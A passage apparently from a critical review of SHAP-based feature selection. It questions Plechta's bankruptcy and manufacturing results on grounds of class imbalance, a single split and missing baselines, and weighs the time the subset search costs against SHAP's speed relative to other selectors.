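On the manufacturing data, four features were enough, but accuracy clearly fell with three. The bankruptcy results are weaker evidence of the selection's quality, because even a single feature gave 96.5% accuracy. Few companies go bankrupt, so a model that never predicted bankruptcy would probably score about as high. Plechta used one split and one seed, and did not compare SHAP with another selector or with random sets of features. Any method that cut the features to six might have saved as much time.

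The search for a smaller set also takes time. The training times that Plechta reports for the bankruptcy data, from 95 features down to 6, add up to about 4,060 seconds, four times as long as training once on all 95. Each later retraining saves about 940 seconds, so the search saves time overall only after four retrainings. Computing the SHAP values takes additional time that these figures don't include.

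SHAP is moderately fast compared with other selectors. In a speed test on simulated data with 5,000 cases in *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection*, SHAP was about as fast as mutual information and mRMR. All three were about 100 times faster than the slowest methods, including PPFS, but about 100 times slower than simple filters such as the chi-squared test. Built-in importance requires almost no computation beyond training the model. If it gives nearly the same ranking as SHAP, as it did for extremely randomised trees in the card-fraud study, computing SHAP values just to select features is hard to justify.
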